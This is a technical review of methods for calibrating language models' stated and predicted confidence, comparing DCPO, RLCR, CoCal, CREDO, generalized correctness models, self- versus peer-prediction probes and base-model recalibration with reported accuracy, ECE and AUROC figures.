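The target t is the average of the response's own grade and its group's accuracy. If six of eight responses are right, the group's accuracy is 0.75, so the target is 0.875 for each right response and 0.375 for each wrong one. The group's accuracy is a less noisy measure of a question's difficulty than a single grade, and the individual grade rewards the model for distinguishing right responses from wrong ones. The average ECE over the five mathematics sets was 0.209 with the group's accuracy alone as the target, 0.138 with the individual grade alone, and 0.128 with both.

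Ma and colleagues prove that confidence trained separately will be accurate on average under a strictly proper scoring rule. But their reward uses an absolute difference, which isn't such a rule because a model maximises it by reporting the median of the targets instead of the mean. If six of a model's eight responses are right and it can't tell which, it should report 75% for all of them, but the reward is highest if it reports 87.5%. If only two are right, it should report 25%, but the reward is highest at 12.5%. DCPO therefore gives the model some incentive to report confidence that is too high or too low, although the method works reasonably well in practice.

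### Does accuracy conflict with calibration?

Ma and colleagues justify the separation with a theoretical argument that training for accuracy and training for calibration pull an overconfident model in opposing directions. It rests on four premises:

1. Each complete response y has a confidence score φ(y) between 0 and 1. The model's confidence on a question x is the average score of the responses it might give, weighted by their probabilities π(y|x):

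   Conf(x) = Σ π(y|x) φ(y)

2. The model is overconfident, so Conf(x) is higher than its accuracy on the question.
3. Right responses tend to have higher scores than wrong ones.
4. Training for calibration closes the gap by lowering Conf(x), and treats accuracy as a fixed target.

If the scores themselves can't change, the model can lower Conf(x) only by giving high-scoring responses less often. Those responses are more often right, so accuracy falls. In the paper's notation, the agreement between the two directions of training is

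−k × Cov(R, φ)

where R is 1 for a right response and 0 for a wrong one, Cov is the covariance, and k is positive for an overconfident model. By the third premise the covariance is positive, so the agreement is negative.

For example, suppose half of a model's responses to a question are right and score 0.9, and the other half are wrong and score 0.7. Its confidence is 0.8 and its accuracy is 50%. Under these premises, it can become less confident only by giving the wrong responses more often.

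The fourth premise is doubtful because a model can also close the gap by becoming more accurate. The penalty in the paper's proof depends on the model's current accuracy, but the derivation leaves out the effect of changing it. If the penalty is the squared gap, including this effect changes the result to

k × [Var(R) − Cov(R, φ)]

where Var is the variance. This is never negative, because R is either 0 or 1 and the scores stay between 0 and 1. The conflict therefore comes from treating accuracy as fixed.

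The first premise also causes difficulties when the model writes its confidence after the answer. The confidence is then part of the response, so "1932, 80%" and "1932, 50%" are different responses with the same answer. The model can lower its confidence by giving the second more often, without changing how often it answers 1932. Training could still interfere with the answers if the penalty applies to every token, because it may then also discourage the reasoning that led to the high confidence. That is a reason to choose carefully which tokens to penalize, but it doesn't mean that better calibration has to reduce accuracy.

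The argument also doesn't describe RLCR well, because RLCR compares each answer's confidence with that answer's own grade, not with the average grade for the question. In the example above, the calibration penalty is 0.01 for a right response and 0.49 for a wrong one, so right responses score better even on the calibration term.

The experimental evidence for separate rewards is stronger. When Ma and colleagues removed the separation from DCPO and kept the rest, average accuracy fell from 60.8% to 57.3% and the ECE rose from 0.128 to 0.258. RLCR also combines its rewards, but its ECE was 0.139 in the same tests, so combining them doesn't always do this much harm.

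### How the methods compare

In the original DCPO tests, training reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B's stated confidence from 0.435 to 0.128. Three other groups have since trained the same chatbot with RLCR and DCPO on the same collection of about 40,000 mathematics problems. Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) repeated each run three times in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) compared five confidence-training methods in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. The groups used different mathematics test sets, so the figures are comparable only within a row.

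| Tests by | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | Accuracy, DCPO | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR | ECE, DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4% | 56.5% | 60.8% | 0.372 | 0.139 | 0.128 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6% | 68.2% | 72.2% | 0.199 | 0.159 | 0.217 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 0.315 | 0.145 | 0.122 |

In the third comparison, *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reports that RLCR was 4.9 percentage points less accurate than DCPO but better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.105 against DCPO's 0.139.

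RLCR was better calibrated than correctness-only training in all three rows of the table, whereas DCPO was slightly worse calibrated than correctness-only training in the tests by Fan and colleagues. DCPO was better calibrated than RLCR in two of the four comparisons and worse in the other two. It beat RLCR more consistently on accuracy, by four to five points in three of the comparisons. Separate rewards therefore seem to help more with preserving accuracy than with improving calibration.

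In tests by Ma and colleagues, the RLCR model was slightly more accurate than the correctness-only model on the three easier test sets but less accurate on the two hardest. It solved 33% of the AIME 2024 problems, compared with 40% for the correctness-only model, and 24% of the AIME 2025 problems, compared with 28%. This fits with RLCR's weaker incentive to solve problems that the model expects to get wrong, though each competition has only 30 problems.

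The comparison also depends on the prompt. The correctness-only model solved 57.4% of the problems when it had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it didn't. DCPO's 60.8% is a clear improvement over the first result but about equal to the second.

### Separate rewards, shared weights

DCPO applies one reward to the answer tokens and another to the confidence tokens, but the same weights produce both. An update that improves the confidence tokens can therefore also change the model's later answers.

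Ni and colleagues separate the weights as well. Their method, CoCal, trains the chatbot with ordinary GRPO and collects the graded responses. A four-layer companion network then learns to predict each grade from the internal states of the chatbot's last layer. The companion doesn't affect the chatbot's weights, so the answers are the same as with GRPO alone. The companion scores a response in about 0.2 milliseconds, compared with the 372 milliseconds the chatbot takes to write it.

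On five sets of mathematics problems, the CoCal system was 9.9 points more accurate than RLCR and 5.0 points more accurate than DCPO. It also had the lowest ECE (0.096) and the highest AUROC (0.90, against 0.86 for RLCR and 0.83 for DCPO). Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the prompt, because CoCal's chatbot doesn't have to state its confidence. The method's main limitation is that it doesn't improve the chatbot's own stated confidence, so other software has to show the companion's score to the user and needs access to the chatbot's internal states.

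Sharing weights can also improve accuracy. Fan and colleagues propose a method called CREDO, in which the training program gives an answer more influence when its grade differs sharply from the model's confidence, as with a confident mistake or an unexpected success. In one run, this raised accuracy on mathematics from 72.1% to 75.3%. Because CREDO uses the model's confidence to train its answers, it links the two instead of separating them.

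### What confidence training changes inside the model

Confidence could still be fairly separable within shared weights if training mainly changes how the model reports information it already has. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this on factual questions. They used RLCR's reward, which works out to 2q − q² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. Training reduced the ECE from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

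They compared the model before and after training in three ways:

- **Predictions at each position.** They measured how much the model's token probabilities had changed at each point in a response. The change was concentrated at the digit that states the confidence, with little change in the reasoning.
- **Predictions at each layer.** They converted the internal state at the confidence digit into a prediction, layer by layer. Before training, both right and wrong answers ended with most of the probability on high digits. Afterwards, the late layers moved wrong answers towards low digits.
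- **Similarity of internal states.** They compared the overall pattern of internal states at the confidence digit, on a scale where 1 means identical geometry. The similarity stayed close to 1 in every layer.

Guo, Gu and colleagues also trained a model to write a special marker whenever its reasoning became unreliable. This changed the late layers much more than training a model to state its confidence did, although the weights changed by a similar amount. They conclude that confidence training sharpens a signal that was already there, while the marker requires a new internal state.

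These measurements fit that conclusion but don't prove it, since a small change in the internal states could still add new information. Fan and colleagues tested this more directly. They averaged all the confidence numbers a model could have written, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using the one it did write. For the correctness-only model, this raised the AUROC on mathematics from 0.775 to 0.864 without retraining. RLCR's AUROC was 0.852 by the same method, so the correctness-only model could rank its answers about as well without confidence training. The correctness-only model's ECE was still higher, at 0.192 against 0.163, so RLCR had improved the scale of the numbers more than the information behind them.

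CoCal's results support this too, because the companion detected a strong signal in a chatbot trained only for correctness. Ma and colleagues suggested that such training distorts the internal representation, after a separate classifier predicted errors poorly. But their classifier received only the probabilities of the most likely tokens, so it couldn't have used information present only in the internal states.

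### The limits set by a model's starting confidence

If training mainly sharpens existing behaviour, its results also depend on how the model behaves beforehand. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B before any confidence training. All three models mostly stated one of a few high confidence levels. Fewer than 5% of their responses gave a confidence below 50%, even though many of the answers were wrong. The researchers call this initial distribution the confidence prior.

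Reinforcement learning can reward only the numbers that a model actually writes. Wang and colleagues prove that the push on each possible number is proportional to its probability:

push on number i = πᵢ × (uᵢ − average reward)

where πᵢ is the probability of writing that number and uᵢ is its expected reward. If "30%" is the honest answer but the model writes it once in a thousand responses, the push towards it is tiny. Even if 5% of responses had confidence below 50% and these were spread evenly, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain none at all.

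When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, the ECE fell during training but the AUROC didn't rise. They conclude that the model learned to choose among its usual confidence numbers so that they matched its average accuracy, without learning which answers were wrong. The trained model's stated confidence also responded too little to difficulty. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower. In the final tests, however, RLCR had an AUROC of 0.82 on mathematics, compared with 0.72 for the original chatbot, so it had learned to distinguish some of its errors.

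Training with this kind of reward sometimes barely changes a model's stated confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes several attempts to train a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with a reward like RLCR's. In the longest run, the mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 over 437 training steps, while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers had done little to tune these runs, so the failure may be due more to their settings than to the method. Supervised fine-tuning from the same starting point reduced the ECE to 0.031.

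Wang and colleagues use supervised fine-tuning to prepare the model for reinforcement learning. Their method, CalibSFT, samples 50 responses to each question and labels each response with a confidence level, which is the average of its own grade and the share of the 50 that were right. It then trains the model on equal numbers of responses for each confidence level, so the model learns to use the whole scale. It trains the confidence on all responses but the reasoning only on the right ones, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

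Starting from CalibSFT improved the calibration and discrimination of all five reinforcement learning methods. These are the results for RLCR:

| Test sets | Start | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Original chatbot | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.86 |
| Other subjects | Original chatbot | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.69 |
| Other subjects | CalibSFT | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.71 |

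CalibSFT without the reinforcement learning did not transfer as well to other subjects. It had learned a better confidence scale, but its AUROC on those subjects was 0.61, below the original chatbot's 0.66, so it had become worse at picking out errors.

Fan and colleagues avoid the problem by not having the model write a number at all. CREDO reserves two special tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and computes

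confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

The training program can calculate exactly how each weight affects this value, so it can adjust the weights directly to reduce the squared error, without first needing the model to generate a better number. Because the confidence can take any value between 0 and 1, there were 372 usable thresholds for deciding which mathematics answers to accept, compared with 15 for RLCR and 22 for DCPO. In one run, CREDO had an ECE of 0.094 and an AUROC of 0.93. As with CoCal, the user sees this confidence only if other software displays it.

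## A second model that predicts when the first is wrong

CREDO and CoCal both take their confidence from the answering model's token probabilities or internal states. A separate language model could instead read the question and the finished answer, and estimate the probability that the answer is right. It can't change the answer. Because it needs only text, it also works for closed chatbots. A possible weakness is that it can't use any privileged knowledge the answering model may have.

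In 2022 experiments by Mielke and colleagues and by Kadavath and colleagues, an outside model predicted the first model's errors almost as well as a predictor built on the first model itself. These results suggested that an outside model might lose little by lacking access to the first model's internal states.

A fair test has to give the outsider comparable resources. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, argue that a system introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with equal or less computation. Reading a thermometer to learn whether you have a fever doesn't meet this standard, because anyone else could read the same thermometer. Four GPT and Gemini models failed a test based on the standard, because they were no better at judging whether their own sampling temperature was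 high or low than at judging another model's.

### Predicting one's own errors and another model's

Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, compared Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B. The two chatbots have the same number of layers and the same internal width, so a prediction from either takes about the same amount of computation. Each answered the MMLU exam questions in free text, and a judge model that could see the correct answers graded them. The researchers then fine-tuned adapters on each chatbot to predict its own grades and, in a separate run, the other's. They did this once with only the question as input and once with the graded answer as well.

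| Whose answers | Predictor | AUROC, question only | AUROC, question and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.753 | 0.875 |

When the predictors could see the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at spotting errors, even in Llama's own answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of the questions right and Llama gets 78.3%.

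The question-only test removes most of that advantage, because there is no answer to check. Xiao and colleagues emphasise that Llama predicted its own grades with 77.6% accuracy and Qwen predicted them with 78.2%, but always predicting "right" would also have scored about 78%, so those percentages show very little. The more informative AUROCs average 0.755 for self-prediction and 0.743 for predicting the other chatbot, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

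The researchers also tested five smaller models without training them, in case fine-tuning had hidden an advantage. Qwen3-8B was the best predictor of all five models' errors, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84. Gemma3-4B scored only 0.587 on its own answers, while Qwen3-8B scored 0.822 on them. Only Qwen3-8B predicted its own errors at least as well as every other model did, but it predicted them less well than it predicted the other models' errors.

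### One predictor for eight chatbots

If a model has no special advantage in judging its own answers, a single predictor can serve many chatbots. Xiao and colleagues built one, which they call a Generalized Correctness Model (GCM), by fine-tuning an adapter on Qwen3-8B with about 10,000 graded answers from each of eight chatbots. The chatbots came from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and had 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each training example contained the question, the chatbot's name, its answer and the grade. For comparison, the researchers trained eight more copies of Qwen3-8B, each on one chatbot's answers.

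These are the results for Llama3.1-8B's answers to new MMLU questions:

| Source of the confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, no training | 0.805 | 0.160 |
| Probability of "yes, the answer is right", no training | 0.807 | 0.219 |
| Predictor trained on Llama3.1-8B's answers | 0.857 | 0.017 |
| GCM | 0.890 | 0.023 |

The stated confidence in this table probably comes from Qwen3-8B, not Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute the scores to Qwen3-8B when they discuss a variant with worked examples, so the figure seems to show how well Qwen3-8B judged Llama's answers before training. Results for three other chatbots allow a clearer comparison with self-reports, meaning the probability each chatbot gave to "yes" when asked whether its own answer was right.

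| Chatbot | AUROC, self-report | AUROC, GCM | ECE, self-report | ECE, GCM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | 0.849 | 0.200 | 0.025 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.876 | 0.042 | 0.017 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.877 | 0.074 | 0.029 |

The GCM's training data included Llama3-70B's answers but none from Phi-3-mini or Qwen3-32B, so its ability to predict errors carried over to chatbots outside that data. When Llama3-70B could decline to answer and errors were limited to 5% of the answers given, the GCM allowed 30% more coverage (the share of questions answered) than Llama3-70B's own confidence did.

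These comparisons set a trained predictor against untrained self-reports, so they mainly show the value of graded answers. A fairer comparison is with Qwen3-8B trained to predict its own errors, which had an AUROC of 0.835, against 0.867 for the GCM, but the GCM had eight times as many training examples. When the researchers trained both kinds of predictor for as long as it helped, the GCM's lead on Llama3.1-8B's answers fell from 0.033 to 0.018, so nearly half of the original lead had come from the longer training.

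Calibration also depended on the number of training examples per update. A predictor for Qwen2.5-7B had an ECE of 0.025 with 16 examples and 0.146 with one, although its yes-or-no predictions were slightly more accurate with one.

#### What the predictor uses

Xiao and colleagues removed parts of the input to find out where the GCM's information came from. For Llama3.1-8B's answers, the AUROC was 0.781 with the question alone. Adding the letter of the chosen option raised it to 0.852, and adding the full text of the answer raised it to 0.890. The question shows how hard the task is, the letter lets the GCM check the answer against its own knowledge, and the wording may reveal hesitation or faulty reasoning.

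Without the chatbot's name, the AUROC of the version that received only the question and the letter fell slightly, from 0.852 to 0.847. Xiao and colleagues describe the GCM as learning from each model's history of right and wrong answers. The small effect of removing the name suggests that all the models share much of this history, and that the GCM relies heavily on its own knowledge of the subject.

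A developer who can't train a predictor can instead put some of the model's past graded answers in a judge's prompt. For each new answer, the researchers found the five most similar examples among Llama3.1-8B's graded answers and showed them to an untrained judge. This raised AUROC from 0.833 to 0.862 with Qwen3-32B as the judge, but lowered it from 0.805 to 0.785 with Qwen3-8B. It also took about 2.6 seconds per answer, compared with about 0.125 for the GCM.

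### Weaker transfer to new questions

The GCM transferred less well to new kinds of questions than to new chatbots. Xiao and colleagues trained it on MMLU and tested it on trivia questions from TriviaQA. It ranked answers by how likely they were to be correct about as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself (AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895), but its probabilities were less well calibrated (ECE of 0.105 against 0.023). Kadavath and colleagues' trivia-trained predictor showed the same pattern when tested on arithmetic.

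The researchers set aside 5% of the TriviaQA data, about 700 graded answers, and used it to recalibrate the GCM by fitting a smooth curve from its confidence to the share of right answers. The ECE fell to 0.031 and the AUROC stayed at 0.896. A developer who moves a predictor to a new subject therefore still needs some graded answers from that subject, but far fewer than for training a new predictor.

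Training on both datasets from the start was only a partial substitute. For Llama3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA, a GCM trained this way had a slightly higher AUROC than one trained only on TriviaQA (0.910 versus 0.905), but a worse ECE (0.046 versus 0.029).

### Questions on which models disagree

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz et al., 2026) argues that tests like these can hide privileged knowledge. In its experiments, two models were typically both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. Suppose models A and B each have private signals about their own errors. Because their errors mostly coincide, a probe that reads B's signals will also predict A's errors well, and it can match A's self-prediction even though A has information of its own.

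The researchers tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, on three sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They recorded each model's internal states at the end of the question, before it answered, and trained simple probes on those states to predict whether a given model would answer correctly. A self-probe uses the states of the model that answers. A peer probe uses another model's states for the same question, but is still trained on whether the answering model was correct.

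On the full test sets, self-probes had no consistent advantage. Gemma's self-probes led on factual questions, but Gemma's states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models' errors, so those states may just represent questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues then restricted the test to questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Knowing how hard a question is in general helps little here, because both models answered the same question. Predicting which one was right requires information specific to a model.

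The researchers trained the probes on all the questions and tested them only on the disagreements. Retraining them on the disagreements would have given the outsider a shortcut. On those questions, A is right exactly when B is wrong, so a probe could reverse B's signals about B's own errors to predict A's errors, without any information from A.

#### A small advantage on facts

The self-probes led in all nine combinations of model and factual dataset, and every lead was statistically significant. They had no advantage in mathematics. The lead on facts was about 5%, but this is not five points of AUROC. It is the share of the peer probe's shortfall that the self-probe makes up:

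gap closed = (self − peer) / (1 − peer)

If the peer probe has an AUROC of 0.50 and the self-probe 0.525, the lead is 0.025 and the gap closed is 5%.

The absolute scores were low. In a follow-up that added the larger Qwen3-32B, Gemma's average lead across layers on TriviaQA was 0.034, or 6.8% of the gap. Those figures imply an average AUROC of about 0.50 for the peer probe and 0.53 for the self-probe, so even the self-probe barely beat chance. At the best layer, the lead was 0.081 and the self-probe scored about 0.56. Across the four models and three factual datasets, the average leads ranged from zero to 0.034, and nine of the twelve were statistically significant.

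The test may also exaggerate the size of the private signal. A peer probe trained on all questions learns to treat signs that B will succeed as signs that A will too. Those signs give wrong predictions on questions where only one of the models succeeds, so part of the self-probe's lead may come from the peer probe's errors. This affects the size of the advantage more than its existence, because the signs could cause those errors only if they were specific to B.

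Ashuach and colleagues considered whether the disagreements might just be harder questions. They argue that greater difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, but the peer probes lost much more. The layers where the signal appears also support their interpretation. On factual questions, the self-probe had no lead in the early layers, and its lead grew from roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network. They think this reflects fact recall, which can succeed in one model and fail in another.

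In mathematics, any model may be able to judge a problem's difficulty by reading it. But the probes read the model's state before it started solving the problem, and a signal available only from its internal states could arise later. CoCal's companion network detected errors well from the internal states of finished responses, but this doesn't show how well another model could have detected them from the text alone. One of the two mathematics datasets was also small, with 142 to 216 disagreements for each pair of models.

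The two papers' findings are compatible. Neither found a reliable advantage for self-prediction across a full set of questions, and Xiao and colleagues did not test disagreements separately. The private signal on facts is also small compared with what an outsider can gain from other sources, such as reading the answer, which raised the GCM's AUROC by 0.109. A developer will therefore usually gain more from a knowledgeable predictor that reads the answer than from access to the chatbot's internal states. The private signal could matter more for obscure facts that the predictor doesn't know either.

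### Self-reports and self-explanations

A chatbot's stated confidence may not reflect a private signal in its internal states. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models, including versions of GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer each question in six benchmarks. They then compared the models in pairs to test whether, when one answered yes and the other no, the confident one was more likely to be right.

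The confidence was almost useless for this purpose. On factual questions, the average correlation between differences in confidence and differences in performance was 0.037, where 1 would be a perfect match. This correlation vanished when Moran and Whiting compared only models with similar overall accuracy. One mathematics benchmark had a higher correlation, 0.072, because reasoning models often solved the problem while deciding whether they could.

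Moran and Whiting measured a model's confidence by asking it the same yes-or-no question 20 times and taking its share of "yes" replies. In six of seven tests, the average reply of all the models predicted the model's errors better than its own confidence did. For Claude 3 Haiku on factual questions, the AUROC was 0.750 with the group average and 0.622 with its own confidence. Part of the group's advantage may be that averaging over many models reduces noise.

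A model's internal states can contain information that its self-reports leave out. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) examined 1,452 wrong answers and tried to predict whether the model would recognise each error when asked to check it. A probe of the internal states achieved an AUROC of 0.917, compared with 0.646 for stated confidence and token probability combined. This result doesn't show that the information was private to the model, because there was no comparison with another model's states.

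*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) found a similar weakness in models' predictions of their own behaviour. It covered nine kinds of test, mostly of conduct such as giving in to pressure or breaking rules. In the one test of correctness, models saw the exact questions and then predicted how their accuracy would vary. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.43 with the real results. The average of other models' predictions about themselves had a higher correlation with those results (0.62), and the other models' measured accuracy had a higher one still (0.83). Only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy was specific to one model, so self-knowledge could add little. But self-prediction was also weak on behaviours that differed much more between models.

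The best evidence that models can report something private comes from their explanations. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and asked for a decision and an explanation. Five other models then predicted what each of the 18 would decide in a similar case, with and without seeing its explanation. Seeing the explanation reduced prediction errors by 11% to 37%.

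To test whether the source of the explanation mattered, the researchers replaced the model's own explanation with one from a model in another family that had made the same decision. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families. The share of prediction errors it corrected was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher, which is probably around one point of accuracy. Some of this advantage may come from access to the model's written reasoning, but the Gemma models had no written reasoning and still showed the advantage. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong conclusion.

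Predicting a decision is also different from predicting an error. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour better than other models could. It points out that a model can do this by working out internally what it would answer, without any representation of how it reaches its answers. This would reveal the answer but not whether it is right. The explanations therefore show that some private information about a model's decisions can reach its text, but they are only indirect evidence about its confidence.

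### Granite's warning about other models' answers

IBM Research warns against using the Granite adapter on other models' answers. That warning is too strict as a general rule, because the GCM was well calibrated on two chatbots whose answers were not in its training data.

The warning is still sensible for the Granite adapter, which learned from a single chatbot. Suppose Granite is right 80% of the time on some type of question and another chatbot only 60%. If the adapter gave both chatbots' answers the same scores, and those scores were accurate for Granite, they would be 20 points too high on average for the other chatbot. Recalibrating the scores on the other chatbot's graded answers could correct this average error.

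Recalibration could not correct a poor ranking, and a poor ranking is a greater risk on factual questions. The adapter runs on Granite's own weights, so its scores may partly reflect whether Granite can recall the fact. When Granite and the other chatbot differ in which facts they can recall, that signal could mislead the adapter, as B's signals misled the peer probes. A developer who wants one scorer for several chatbots should therefore train it on answers from several, as Xiao and colleagues did, and test it on graded answers from each chatbot it will score.

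## Using the base model to correct the chatbot's confidence

The GCM needed tens of thousands of graded answers to learn when other models go wrong. For many chatbots, the base model might help without any grading. If its token probabilities are well calibrated and post-training distorted them, a developer could use the base model's probabilities to correct the chatbot's confidence.

### What post-training does to token probabilities

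OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the problem widely known with two calibration curves. They showed that GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before post-training, but matched it much less well afterwards.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six newer chatbots with their base models on MMLU. They also ran each chatbot without its chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into turns, to see whether the format alone was to blame. These are the averages for the six pairs:

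| Version | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 68% | 0.06 |
| Chatbot without chat template | 72% | 0.19 |
| Chatbot with chat template | 73% | 0.22 |

Every chatbot was worse calibrated than its base model, and post-training itself caused most of the decline. The chatbots were also worse calibrated when the researchers asked the models to state their confidence in each answer option as a percentage. Their average expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.61, compared with 0.39 for the base models.

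The chatbots were also more confident in an answer when it appeared in their own turn than when it appeared in the user's turn. The difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers measured confidence. Moving the answer to the user's turn is a simple correction that doesn't need the base model, and it lowered the ECE by 0.10 to 0.26. However, the test covered all four options for each question, three of which were wrong, so anything that lowered confidence in every option would have lowered the ECE.

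The effect of post-training on calibration depends on the method. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, compared three versions of Mistral 7B and found that preference tuning badly damaged calibration, while the version with only supervised fine-tuning was better calibrated. In *Know When You're Wrong* (2026), supervised fine-tuning reduced the calibration error of Qwen3-4B from 0.163 to 0.034, whereas preference tuning and GRPO made its confidence less reliable. But in *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), OLMo 2 7B was already overconfident after supervised fine-tuning, with an expected calibration error of 0.16 on trivia questions. The error rose to 0.20 after preference tuning and 0.21 after reinforcement learning.

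This pattern has exceptions. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) tested models that answer questions about images, and after fine-tuning, their calibration improved on more datasets than it worsened on.

### Why base models tend to be calibrated

Nakkiran and colleagues argue that base models become calibrated as a by-product of learning to predict text, although nobody trains them to report confidence. Suppose a base model assigns a 70% probability to one answer for each question in a group, but only 60% of those answers are right. Lowering those probabilities would improve its predictions, and the correction is simple enough that pretraining should already have made it.

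The argument assumes that the network can estimate, before it writes the first word, which answer it will give, because it needs that estimate to make the adjustment. This is plausible for "What is the capital of France?" but much less so for a long calculation. Rewards for correct or preferred answers don't penalise the error in the same way, so the argument gives no reason to expect calibration after reinforcement learning.

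Nakkiran and colleagues tested this in more than 650 experiments. They drew 50 responses to each question, grouped them by meaning, and used the share of responses in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence. They were poorly calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned before answering, and many of the chatbots were poorly calibrated too.

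### BaseCal

Tan and colleagues propose two ways to use a base model's probabilities. In BaseCal-ReEval, the chatbot answers as usual, and the software feeds the question and the answer to the base model. The base model writes nothing. The software reads off the probability it gives to each token of the chatbot's answer and takes the average:

confidence = (1/T) Σ P_base(yₜ | question, earlier tokens of the answer)

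where yₜ is the t-th of the answer's T tokens.

This means running a second model of the same size. BaseCal-Proj avoids most of that cost by estimating the base model's last-layer state from the chatbot's:

h_base ≈ W h_chatbot + b

The researchers run both models on the same questions and answers and adjust the matrix W and the vector b to minimise the squared difference between the estimated and actual states. Afterwards, the software needs only this projection and the base model's output layer, which turns the estimated state into token probabilities. The chatbot still writes from its original states, so its answers don't change.

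Neither version needs graded answers. BaseCal-ReEval requires no training, and BaseCal-Proj is trained only to reproduce the base model's states, which a developer can compute for any question. Because neither version is trained on correctness, the method relies entirely on the base model's probabilities being a good guide to it.

The table shows ECEs averaged over the chatbot versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and OLMo 2 7B. The last column shows temperature scaling, which does use graded answers.

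| Questions | Chatbot's token probability | Stated confidence | BaseCal-Proj | BaseCal-ReEval | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| WebQuestions | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| SQuAD | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| MMLU | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

In the paper's main result, BaseCal-ReEval reduced ECE by an average of 42.9% compared with the best baselines that use no graded answers, from 0.287 (the average for stated confidence) to 0.164. BaseCal-Proj reduced it by 35.3%, to an average of 0.186.

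The averages combine very different results across datasets. BaseCal nearly matched temperature scaling on TriviaQA, but it was still off by more than 25 points on Natural Questions and SQuAD, so a developer could not take its percentages literally. BaseCal-Proj's advantage is that it transfers better to new questions than temperature scaling does. In tests on Llama, a projection trained on one set of free-form questions did about as well on another set, while a temperature fitted to one set had an ECE 0.089 higher on average when applied elsewhere.

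Tan and colleagues don't report AUROC. They show that answers above a given confidence threshold were more accurate with BaseCal-Proj, but lowering every score would also have this effect, because fewer answers would pass. The Brier scores are more informative. On TriviaQA, BaseCal-ReEval and temperature scaling both averaged about 0.18, which suggests that the base model corrected the scale of the confidence scores but ranked the answers no better than the chatbot had. For Llama on MMLU, however, both methods had an ECE between 0.03 and 0.04, but BaseCal-ReEval had a Brier score of 0.147, against 0.202 for temperature scaling. Both methods scored the same answers, so the base model's probabilities must have separated right answers from wrong ones better than the chatbot's did.

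### Fitting a temperature to the base model

An earlier method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), uses much less information from the base model. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses DACA to fit a single temperature, the one that brings the chatbot's probabilities closest to the base model's on ungraded multiple-choice questions.

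If the two models prefer different answers on enough questions, the shared temperature will be pushed too high, making the chatbot underconfident everywhere. Suppose a question has two options, and the chatbot gives B 95% while the base model gives it 30%. Temperature scaling can't change which option the chatbot prefers, so it can't lower B below 50%. The closest it can get to 30% is 50%, which requires an infinite temperature.

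The base model's 30% is also the wrong target if post-training taught the chatbot something new about the question. Luo and colleagues therefore use only the questions on which both models give the same answer, so the base model's confidence applies to the chatbot's answer too. That confidence is probably a little low, since agreement between the two models is some evidence that the answer is right.

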